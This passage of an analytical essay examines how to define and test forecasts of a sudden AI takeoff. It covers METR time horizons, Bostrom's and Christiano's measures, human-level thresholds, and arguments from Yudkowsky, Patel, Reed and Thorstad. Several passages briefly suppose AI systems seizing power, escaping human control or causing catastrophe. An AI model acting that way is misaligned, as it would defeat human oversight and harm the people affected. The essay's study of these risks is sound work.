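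The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian then tested the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without requiring the relationship to be a straight line. They found that difficulty barely increases with length for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. If a system improved at a constant pace, its horizon would grow rapidly through the 2-to-30-minute range, which would look like a short takeoff on a chart of true horizons. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship is a straight line for longer tasks either.

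The length of a horizon is also less certain than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Such an error would not change the doubling time, because it would multiply every horizon by the same factor. The kind of work matters even more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's tasks are 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI measured on its own research work.

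A forecaster can thus predict that the doubling time of horizons will fall from six months to two, and others can check the prediction if the test tasks are long enough. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements were unreliable above 16 hours. Claiming that a one-month horizon would amount to human-level AI is riskier, because that depends on the level and on which tasks the horizon covers.

A system's time horizon can also become infinite without its abilities becoming unlimited. If an AI system has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, its horizon is about 69% of its mean time between failures, so if one becomes infinite, the other does too. In Ord's view, this would mean only that the system had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the benchmark, however long. It might still be uncreative or slow to learn. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon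 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a gap of this sort in existing AI models, which METR asked to design new evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Ord also doubts that an infinite horizon would speed up self-improvement much, since the horizon measures how long a system can keep going rather than how fast it works.

Whether a sudden change has already happened can also depend on the measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indexes show no such break. For 2024, only the size of the acceleration depended on the measure. Epoch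 AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it at 90% on Epoch's own index and 40% on time horizons.

### Speed without a scale of intelligence

Proponents have several ways to define the speed of a takeoff without saying how many units of intelligence it covers.

Bostrom measures a takeoff by the clock time between human-level AI and superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The definition needs only a ranking of systems with human-level AI and superintelligence marked on it. Renumbering the systems in between therefore doesn't change how long the takeoff lasts, which is enough to answer the strongest version of the objection.

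Measuring a takeoff by the time between two levels of intelligence works only if people can recognise both levels. If one observer thinks AI reached human level in 2026 and another says 2029, they will disagree by three years about the length of the same takeoff. Bostrom's middle category is broad. It includes a takeoff of three months, which would leave governments almost no time to react, and one of nine years, which is longer than most governments stay in office.

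In 2018 Christiano proposed a test that leaves out intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world economic output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with around 3% now, so even his slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history.

The test uses economic output adjusted for inflation, which statisticians already publish, and it measures how much warning the economy would give. It does not depend on the kind of growth. Suppose output doubled in four years, then in two, then in one, with each later doubling also taking half as long as the one before. This would count as slow under Christiano's test because the four-year doubling came first, even though output would become infinite a year after the one-year doubling ended.

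World output may be a poor guide to what AI can do. A company could keep a superintelligence to itself for months, and customers, regulators and builders take time to adjust. If such a system seized power or caused a catastrophe during that time, the takeoff would be over before it appeared in the statistics. Cheap robots of ordinary intelligence could also double output without any superintelligence.

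Davidson and his colleagues compare the speed of AI progress with its past rate. In 2025 he and Tom Houlden asked how likely AI-driven software research was to compress more than three years of progress, or more than ten, into less than one year. This measures what most people mean by an acceleration, and it applies even to a takeoff that levels off well below superintelligence. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if the feedback loop were too weak to keep progress accelerating.

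Whether progress counts as sudden depends on which past years it is compared with. Suppose AI software went through 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 doublings in five successive years, and 16 in the sixth. The sixth year would bring as much progress as the previous five combined, but the pace would only have doubled, as it had in each of the three years before.

A forecaster can avoid both this problem and the choice of scale by asking when human researchers, working at their old pace, would have reached the level that AI has now reached. If that date moves ten years later with each year that passes, progress is ten times faster on any scale, because renumbering the levels doesn't change the dates. But nobody can observe what human researchers would have done.

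The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives dates for a series of milestones, from AI that surpasses the best engineers at the coding involved in AI research, through AI that surpasses the best researchers, to superintelligence. Like Bostrom, the group measures takeoff by elapsed time, but it uses more milestones. Observers can check the early intervals before the later ones occur, and can see at which stage a takeoff stalls. But someone has to design a fair test for each milestone, and the best evidence may be inside the companies. The milestones may also arrive out of order, because AI systems can be superhuman at one kind of research task and poor at another.

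### One year under four definitions

Suppose that in a single year AI software gains as much as in the previous five, while world output grows by 4%.

The description depends on an unstated choice of scale. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad distinguishes relative growth, where going from 1 to 2 matches going from 2 to 4, from absolute growth, where it matches going from 2 to 3. Suppose software efficiency had tripled in each of the five years, from 1 to 243. An equal absolute gain in the following year would take it to 485, less than the 729 it would have reached by tripling again, so that year would be a slowdown. An equal relative gain would multiply efficiency by another 243, to about 59,000. The table uses relative growth.

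| Definition | What the observer has to know | Verdict on the year |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's clock time | When AI reached human level and when it reached superintelligence | None yet; moderate if both happened at opposite ends of the year |
| Christiano's doublings of output | World output, year by year | None yet, because output has not doubled within a year |
| Years of progress in one year | The rate of progress in a fixed set of past years | Five years in one: above the three-year mark, below the ten-year mark |
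| Dated milestones | Which tests AI systems passed, and when | None without the test results |

Only the comparison with past progress lets us judge from the stated facts whether the change is sudden, and the result still depends on what counts as progress. Suppose better software normally supplies half of all AI progress and more hardware the other half. Five years' worth of software progress in one year then equals two and a half ordinary years of overall progress, and the usual year of hardware progress adds another half, for a total of three years' progress rather than five.

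A 243-fold gain in efficiency isn't enough to apply Bostrom's definition, because it doesn't determine how intelligent the systems are. A company could use the gain to run 243 times as many copies of the same system. If that system was below human level in January and the company changed nothing else, no takeoff in Bostrom's sense has begun. If the company instead used the gain to build a better system that passed human level and reached superintelligence during the year, the takeoff is already over.

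World output takes almost 18 years to double at 4% growth, so Christiano's test is still undecided. The same laboratory results in the first year could precede either a fast or a slow takeoff. The takeoff would be fast if AI spread through the economy the following year and output doubled, but slow if output instead grew by 19% a year for four years, which would double it, before any one-year doubling.

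A sceptic who cites the 4% and a proponent who cites the software could therefore both be right about this year. They would be disagreeing about what "takeoff" means or what happens next.

### Which versions observers can test

Christiano's version is the most definite, since statistical agencies already collect the figures and neither side can redefine them afterwards. But it can't settle the question until output has doubled within one year or within four, which may be too late to be useful.

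A forecast about compressed progress is testable if it names a measurable quantity and the past years that serve as the standard. An example is "Within one year, the computing power needed to reach today's scores on these tests will fall by as much as it fell between 2021 and 2026, as a ratio." Efficiency has natural units, so this forecast could clearly fail. However, it predicts a software explosion, and its author would need a further argument to conclude that superintelligence would follow.

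Bostrom's measure of takeoff in clock time and the dated milestones are only as definite as the tests that mark the start and end. "AI will go from human level to superintelligence within a year" is too vague to score. It becomes testable if the forecaster specifies in advance which tasks mark the start, which mark the end, and who judges them. Those tests can be crude, because a one-year limit doesn't require agreement on units of intelligence between the two points.

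Claims about the size of differences in intelligence have no definite content without a scale. Examples are "AI will become a hundred times as intelligent as people" and "intelligence will grow faster than exponentially". The claim that intelligence will become infinite at some point is better defined, because switching between similar scales doesn't change it, but no finite set of observations could confirm it. A proponent can still predict a sudden takeoff, which requires only a defined start, a defined end and the time between them.

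## Whether human-level AI marks a starting point

Most forecasts of a sudden takeoff place its start at human-level AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes human-level AI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. But "a sudden takeoff after human-level AI" combines two predictions, either of which could come true without the other. One is that AI will become general, and the other is that AI capabilities will start to rise much faster than they do now.

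### Four possible futures

AI could become general and also improve rapidly. For example, an AI company might hand its research over to its AI systems in 2028 and, a year later, own a system that diagnoses illness better than the best doctors and plans military campaigns better than the best generals. According to Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, *AI 2027* makes a forecast of this kind, with about a year between the full automation of coding and AI that is vastly better than the best people at every cognitive task.

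Capabilities could also rise rapidly in a few fields while AI stays narrow. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, thinks that within a few years AI models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of AI chips together. He also thinks it reasonable to expect AI to automate research on the design and training data of current kinds of model in two or three years. Running AI would become much cheaper, but he doesn't expect the models to become dramatically different in nature. He says they may not gain economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding. For example, by 2030 a company might run a thousand coding agents for what one costs today and still need people to negotiate its contracts.

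General intelligence could arrive without a rapid rise in capability afterwards. For example, a laboratory might finish a system in 2038 that can do any desk job as well as a competent person, including AI research. If the system works at human speed and needs so many chips that the laboratory can afford to run only 2,000 copies alongside its 2,000 human researchers, research labour doubles and the pace of progress at most doubles. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) doubts that even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away, because he thinks the feedback loop is too weak.

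Or neither might happen for a long time. In 2036, AI systems might write most software and improve by about as much each year as they do now, but still be unable to join a firm and learn a job the way a new employee does. This future is compatible with Ord's views. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he thinks that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible, and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

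Someone who expects both general intelligence and a rapid rise still has to say which comes first. Good and Chalmers put general intelligence first. Dwarkesh Patel now argues for the opposite order. If he is right, "after human-level AI" would be wrong however sudden AI progress turned out to be.

### Ten skills and no single date

Ord reports a common feeling that AGI will require roughly human performance on most of the capabilities researchers test. This is a weaker requirement than matching people on the full range of tasks, and much weaker than Good's. The choice of definition matters because AI skills are very uneven, or "jagged", so they reach human level at different times. Reed mentions AI that outscores Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but can't practise law and loses at noughts and crosses. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says GPT-6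 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but can't be his video editor.

In a simple example, cognitive work consists of ten skills. AI reaches human level at one of them in each year from 2026 to 2034, and at the tenth in 2040. At each skill, AI takes three more years to become far better than the best people. If we count an AI system as superintelligent once it is far better than the best people at nine of the ten skills, superintelligence arrives in 2037.

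| What counts as human-level AI | Date reached | Time until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Human level at one skill | 2026 | 11 years |
| Human level at five skills | 2030 | 7 years |
| Human level at nine skills | 2034 | 3 years |
| Human level at all ten skills | 2040 | superintelligence came 3 years earlier |

Progress is equally fast at every skill, so the differences in the last column come entirely from the definition. The bottom row is possible because human-level AI has to match people at everything, while superintelligence has to surpass them only at almost everything. If AI is late to match people at even one skill, it can become superintelligent before it counts as human-level, and then a takeoff that starts at human-level AI has no meaningful length.

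A proponent could reply that the tenth skill might not matter. If AI were far better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, few people would be reassured by its weakness at noughts and crosses. This reply is reasonable, but it means the proponent cares about particular skills and should name those as the starting point.

### Crossing a line

Even if every skill did reach human level on the same day, nothing else would have to change that day. A girl who grows six centimetres a year doesn't start growing faster when she becomes taller than her mother. AI progress would speed up on passing human level only if something that drives it depended on whether AI or humans were ahead.

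AI research might depend on whether AI has reached human level, because a company has more reason to give work to an AI system once the system does it better than its staff. But companies don't have to wait for AI that is better at everything. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slightly worse version of AGI will come first because it is easier to build, and that this version would already transform the world and accelerate growth. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes him as saying that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, and that AI will accelerate research slightly before it does so significantly, and significantly before it does so radically.

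*Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes early systems such as Codex, a coding assistant, speeding up AI research a little, and near-human systems later doing the vast majority of the work. The early stages therefore take slightly less time than we would otherwise expect, and the late stages take much less. Suppose ten years of work at the human pace separate today's AI from full automation. If AI makes research 1.25 times as fast for the first five years' worth of work, twice as fast for the next three and five times as fast for the last two, the whole job takes just under six years. When AI matches human researchers, research is already going five times as fast as it did without AI. If it then speeds up to ten times the pace without AI, it has doubled at the threshold.

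This argument implies that a jump at human level is less likely, but not that progress will be slow. It implies that powerful AI will arrive sooner, because AI starts helping earlier. Takeoff could still be sudden, in the sense of taking less than a year, because smooth progress can be very fast.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that feedback loops don't turn smooth inputs into smooth outputs. In his example, a nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 further neutrons, but grows if each leads to 1.001. After 10,000 rounds, the first reaction has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its original size, and the second has grown about 22,000-fold. He also accused Christiano of assuming that "before" means five years before rather than five days before. A mediocre self-improver might exist for only a month before a great one replaced it.

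*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* replies that AI has no equivalent of the neutrons that a reactor loses, so any system that can consistently improve itself is already past the critical point in some sense. This goes a little too far, because improvements can dwindle, as in Chalmers's example of gains that halve with each generation. But even if there is a critical point, the chain reaction analogy gives no reason to place it at human level. In the standard research model, whether progress accelerates by itself depends on the returns to AI research, not on how AI compares with people. Human ability matters in the model because people still do part of the work.

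### The last human task

The best argument for a threshold at or near human level is that full automation removes the human bottleneck. According to *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, when AI has automated 95% of a process, the remaining 5% can limit the speed of the whole. That 5% may be taste, creativity, bureaucracy or anything else that takes human time.

If the human and automated parts of a project have to be done one after the other, the human part sets a minimum time for the whole project. A project that takes people 100 days still takes about five if AI can reduce 95 of those days to almost nothing.

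| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast as people | Speed-up if AI is 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 |

If AI works a thousand times as fast as people, automating the last 1% makes research about eleven times faster than it was with 99% automated. That would be a real threshold, but it almost disappears if AI works only ten times as fast, the speed Patel (2026) gives for today's systems in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. How much full automation matters therefore depends on how fast the AI systems are when it happens.

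It also depends on whether the last 1% of the work is automated all at once. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* suggests that Christiano would expect the human part to shrink gradually, so that a breakthrough would at some point need only 0.001 hours of human work before later ones needed none. In the right-hand column, the speed of research would then pass through 500 on its way from 91 to 1,000. Yudkowsky could answer that no AI can do two-thirds of groundbreaking research, because the work needs a fully general mind. The essay argues that this is implausible, since some laboratories probably have interns who do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for certain problems.

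The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating every task would remove the bottleneck. He expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people to keep the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. He cites software as a precedent. A year ago many people expected output to explode once AI could write nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, and he says they ship software only moderately faster and still need engineers.

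The precedent counts against a jump when AI reaches 100% of some listed set of tasks. It is weaker evidence about a company that also needs no people for the work between tasks, because no software team has reached that point. Narayanan treats this closed loop as different in kind. He thinks people could lose control there, and that it is a better target for regulation than superintelligence or a threshold of computing power. He and the proponents therefore agree that removing people altogether would matter, but he doesn't expect ordinary automation to lead there.

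### Chimpanzees and humans

Another argument for a threshold is that the last missing abilities might unlock all the others. Yudkowsky points out that the Wright brothers succeeded with a plane that could fly, not a failed design with four times the wingspan. He thinks truly intelligent machines might likewise come from a discovery rather than from scaling up existing designs.

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence is human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and not much changed. It roughly quadrupled again from chimpanzees to humans, who developed language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. The second change took about seven million of the some 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when most major groups of animals appeared. The same fraction of the history of AI, counted from the field's founding conference in the 1950s, is about one year.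 *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* makes this conversion but rightly calls it very unlikely and forced, because there is no reason to expect AI engineering to follow the same proportions as evolution.

Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, which depended little on technology or on building up culture. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology and culture could therefore go unused for millions of years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares this to a company that designs excellent products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales leap from almost nothing to millions. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such easy gains early, and usefulness should rise more smoothly.

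Yudkowsky concedes that if developers aim for general ability, its growth should look at least somewhat different from what happened in evolution. But he emphasises that human brains, which evolution selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, turned out to be capable of building nuclear power stations. Generality came as a side effect, and he sees no reason to expect developers to get AI with 80% of the range of human ability well before they get the rest.

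*Continuing the takeoffs debate* finds Christiano's answer open to criticism, but its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. The disagreement is about whether simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and whether AI developers will find every simple and powerful change to their systems. Simple changes probably could have improved chimpanzees this much, since humans evolved from similar animals fairly quickly. It is much less certain that developers will find every such change to their systems, because they improve what they measure. If their tests omit an important ability, they could overlook an easy gain for years, as evolution did.

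The comparison suggests that abilities can appear suddenly when a brain improves gradually. It doesn't show how much AI would gain by passing human level, because humans had already crossed the relevant threshold when they began to build civilisations. AI might cross a similar threshold while it was still worse than people at many things. Humans also had the new abilities for thousands of generations before they built power stations, and we can't infer from this single case whether a takeoff would last a month or a decade.

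### Patel's reversed order

Patel thinks the rapid rise would start with AI systems as good as the best people at AI research, which he puts a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. These systems would then make so much progress in a single year that AI at least as good as the best experts in every field would follow by 2030. Human-level AI in the general sense would therefore be a result of the rapid rise and come near its end.

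Patel's argument starts from mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. They reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He sees the same pattern wherever a computer can check answers and AI can practise thousands of times, with AI going from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years.

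He then argues that AI research is such a field. During pretraining, researchers can measure progress by a model's loss on unseen text, which any computer can calculate. They could also measure any design of AI by how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He also suggests testing whether a system that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

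Patel accepts that AI has so far been better at settling conjectures than at posing deep questions, but he thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so they may value a new theory more than a long list of proofs. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method trains a better model, so trying thousands of ideas and borrowing from neighbouring fields would suit them very well. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind current language models, published in 2017. Many researchers had already seen the value of its main component, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier.

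Patel's last step is to argue that better AI research leads to better AI in general. Researchers built the transformer to improve translation, but it also worked well for predicting text and generating images. They tested the first reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding, and the methods later proved useful in many fields. Patel calls GPT-6 narrow but notes that it does basically everything better than GPT-3. He expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as AI made between those two models. A few rounds of narrow progress in AI research could therefore add up to general ability.

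### Who defines the measure

Cindy Wu objected on X that improving on a measure "involves defining it". She thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into exact ones that AI systems can pursue without cheating. That takes data and carefully designed practice tasks, and developers have to pay for repairs when a definition is wrong. In her view, Patel skips the hard part by assuming AI will automate the data work too.

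Patel replied that good measures already exist, and that the loss on unseen text is exactly what pretraining improves. On data, he cited his study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, but the data improved mainly through better ways of filtering text and generating it artificially. Machine learning researchers can do both without expertise in other fields, so automated researchers could too.

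This answer is good for pretraining but weaker for general ability. A company that focused only on lowering loss could miss much of what makes a system useful, as the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 showed. METR's failure to get useful evaluations from AI models also suggests that current AI is weak at the work Wu describes. Ord would add that the method may be less routine than Patel thinks. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists "assuming AI research is just hill-climbing" (repeatedly taking small steps that raise a score) among the common mistakes in forecasting.

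The transformer's history supports Patel up to a point, because its inventors used a narrow measure and got a general result. But we remember it because it generalised. Researchers have tried many other methods that raised a score on one test and did little elsewhere, and automated researchers would need a way to tell the two kinds apart before using a lot of computing power on them.

### Practice in the real world

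Reed goes further than Wu and argues that the necessary measures don't exist inside an AI company. The name "Goodhart Singularity" comes from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. AI systems that improved themselves against benchmarks in an isolated data centre would only appear to approach superintelligence, because their scores would rise without a matching rise in what they could do outside it.

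Reed's first premise is that AI gets good at whatever it can practise, rather than acquiring a single general intelligence that makes it good at everything. Mechanize, which sells practice tasks to AI developers, describes an engineer spending about a week on each task to fix a single failure seen in a leading model. Reed thinks developers wouldn't buy tasks that each fix one failure if general skill came easily.

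Reed adds that AI companies have no record of people doing most kinds of work. Programmers left billions of lines of code online, and that code is the work itself. Negotiators and generals left mostly descriptions and advice, and learning from these is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, the same progress in AI coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He says most skills are still where coding would have been without the internet.

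Reed argues that even if AI could learn from fewer examples, as people do, this wouldn't help where there are no examples. He also doesn't think simulation would solve the problem, because AI researchers in a data centre couldn't tell whether a simulated election had made their system better at winning real ones. Some information doesn't exist until people act. Even customers don't know exactly what they will pay for a new product until someone offers it to them.

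Even in coding, where measures are best, he reports that the people who maintain the software would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of programming ability. But these rejections don't show that the rest of the improvement is worthless. His argument is strongest for skills with slow feedback. If a company learns only after six months whether a sales strategy has worked, ten rounds of trial and error take five years. Running a thousand copies of an AI system would teach the company more in each round but wouldn't shorten the rounds.

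A system that learned new jobs very quickly might not need this practice in advance. People also start unfamiliar jobs without rehearsing them, and most become competent within months. Reed doubts that developers could perfect such an ability without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Patel's unfamiliar video games are an attempt to provide such a set, though it is unclear how much skill at games would carry over to elections or sales. Christiano takes the other side in an interview (*Paul Christiano*, Patel 2026), arguing that even a system trained entirely in a data centre could have abilities that left people with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. That could be true even if the system lacked general intelligence, as long as it had the abilities that mattered.

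Ord warns that even unlimited efficiency might not help with work that is hard to grade. If the automated researchers mostly made AI cheaper and faster, progress would be rapid but narrow, as in the future Lambert describes, and general ability would grow only as fast as AI could learn from the real world. Patel's order would lead to general intelligence only if the improvements included better ways of learning where feedback is scarce.

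### Whether the explosion matters

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) says that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco or reads on technology blogs centres on whether recursive self-improvement is near. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion. He had given part of his reasoning in September, when he published Naam's essay. He wrote then that AI is superhuman in many respects and will soon probably be strongly superhuman in most or all of them, and that the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" whether or not there is an intelligence explosion in 2027.

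This argument is persuasive about where AI will end up if the trend continues, but less so about what people can do before then. A government that has until 2040 can pass laws and amend them when they fail, while one that has until the end of next year may manage only one attempt. The speed also affects who holds the technology, since a six-month lead puts a company much further ahead if AI improves ten times as fast. Smith is right, though, that many dangers don't depend on an explosion, so rejecting the explosion doesn't show that they are remote.

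His argument also concerns how capable AI will be, not how it will affect society. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the two. Models might improve very rapidly while courts, regulators and old computer systems delayed their use. The essay gives the example of someone telling an AI system to invent and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Other AI systems might build the data centres, mines and power stations without waiting for any human customer, but the project would still have to deal with biology, property law and people's views about acceptable risk.

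Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the prediction into claims that self-improvement, superintelligence and the transformation of society are each imminent. He thinks the sceptics' best arguments show at most that each change will be slower or smaller than proponents expect, not that the direction is wrong. Someone could accept that the first two are imminent but expect the third to take decades. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also separates progress in AI from the explosions in technology and industry that might follow.

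Slow adoption of AI doesn't necessarily protect society. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky seriously thinks AI could end the world before ordinary drivers can buy self-driving cars. The cars need government approval, but an AI system wouldn't need approval to seize power. Model progress and social change are different things to forecast, but if Reed is right, slow adoption would hold back the models, because companies would have to use them in the economy to get the data that improves them.

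### Rewording "after human-level AI"

A forecast can still use "human-level AI" as its starting point if the forecaster lists the skills that count and the level AI must reach in each. But if the list covers everything people can do, most of the rise in AI capability may happen before that point. It makes more sense to start from the ability that is supposed to cause the takeoff, which for most proponents is AI research. Narayanan's distinction between tasks and the whole process affects how to word this. If the starting point is "AI can do every research task", people might still be doing work between the tasks. The wording "an AI company's systems have built a better successor with no human work" rules that out.

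The forecast's end point needs its own list of skills, which should include AI research at a higher level than the starting point requires. Superintelligence then can't arrive before the starting point, as it did in the example with ten skills. A version of Patel's forecast might read: "Within three years of the first AI system that builds a better successor without human work, AI will outperform the best specialists in AI research and in at least 90 of these 100 other fields." If AI improved quickly at AI research but slowly in the other fields, the forecast would fail, and Reed would have been right. The forecaster would also have to say whether AI must do the work of those fields in the economy or only pass tests in them, because doing the work could take much longer.

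Another option is to forecast what will happen by a calendar date, which doesn't require agreement on when AI reaches human level. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil thinks it about 20% likely that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo thinks it more than 50% likely. But forecasting a date doesn't measure how long the takeoff lasts, so if such AI arrived in 2028, they would still need a starting point to decide whether the takeoff had been sudden.

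## Whether better AI makes further improvement easier or harder

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that the forecast of a singularity lacks evidence, even if its start, end and time limit are clear. He grants that machines may approach human-level intelligence, but gives five reasons to doubt the growth that is supposed to follow.

### The burden of proof

The first reason is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low probability before we look at the evidence. Someone who starts at 1% and finds evidence that is twenty times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false should move to about 17%, which is still well short of belief.

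Proponents can reply that the starting probability depends on the claim. Thorstad argues against the claim that growth will continue until machines exceed people by about as much as people exceed mice. The claim that three years of AI progress will fit into one is far less extraordinary and deserves a higher starting probability. But proponents who fall back on this weaker claim can't then use the evidence for it as evidence for the stronger one.

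### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad's second reason is that discoveries get harder to make as research proceeds. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are shrewder and live deeper. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty to less than one. Smith (2026), in *A golden age of science is coming*, cites a remark by the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange that makes the same point: people can discover the system of the world only once.

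The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law held only because the industry kept adding researchers and money. Thorstad adds that the difficulty comes from the problem, not the researcher, so handing the work to AI wouldn't remove it. He allows that AI would cope better with one part of it, the growing amount of knowledge a researcher has to master.

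Proponents already build this difficulty into their models. Their predictions depend on the returns to AI research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The chip figures rather favor their case. In 43 years of Moore's law, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Transistor counts therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so r for chips was about 5.

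That figure doesn't carry over to AI software, and chips didn't do the research that improved them. Farming looks less favourable. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet crop yields grew more slowly than before. But even a huge fall in research productivity can't show that self-improvement would slow to a halt unless we also know how much the product improved.

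### Bottlenecks, physics and weak gains

The third reason is bottlenecks. Parts that can't be sped up limit an algorithm, just as the last tasks left to humans limit a research project. If a tenth of the work can't go faster, the whole becomes at most ten times as fast. Thorstad thinks some parts will probably be hard to speed up, because computer scientists have worked on search and neural networks for a long time, and because mines, factories and power stations take time to build. Proponents accept the arithmetic but answer that a tenfold speed-up would be dramatic enough, and that the slow parts need not stay slow, since researchers will work on whatever is holding them up.

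The fourth reason is physical. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad expects any other route to better AI to meet similar limits eventually. A partial answer is that AI could improve without better chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines a case where automated researchers improve only the software while the stock of chips stays fixed. The physics of chip-making can't stop this until the software comes close to the best possible use of those chips, and nobody knows how far away that is.

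Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoirs, in which exponential growth in computing power brought linear gains at best. Felten, writing on the blog of Princeton's centre for technology policy, also finds it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns, as chess does.

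Whether these gains count as linear depends on the scale, as with Elo ratings. Proponents of a sudden takeoff also have a reply that doesn't depend on the scale. If a company's software becomes ten times as efficient, it can run ten times as many AI researchers, so research labour grows in proportion to efficiency even if the researchers are hardly more intelligent. But large groups of researchers duplicate each other's work, which weakens this reply.

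### What Chalmers and Bostrom would need

Thorstad then argues that the two leading philosophical defences don't overcome these doubts. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with the example of Turing, who was only a slightly better designer than most people but produced a computer. Thorstad objects that the example comes from a time when there were still easy discoveries to make, and that it treats skill at design as if it were intelligence. He suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems.

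Chalmers could avoid this shift in meaning by talking about design skill throughout. But it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, and Turing's achievements are a reason to think he was far better than average at design. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) find a similar gap in current AI agents, which can get better at tasks without getting better at producing further improvements. Proponents would do well to drop the Turing example and measure how much improvement each increase in research effort brings today.

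Bostrom gave five reasons to expect that recalcitrance, the resistance of AI to improvement, would stay low. Thorstad finds three of them plausible: engineers could streamline an emulated human brain, give a system more to read, or run it on more hardware. But he sees no reason to think such gains would last long enough to produce superintelligence. The other two reasons are that a single software insight could be decisive, and that AI could shift to general reasoning and apply it to its own design. Thorstad thinks these only restate the hope that AI will stay easy to improve.

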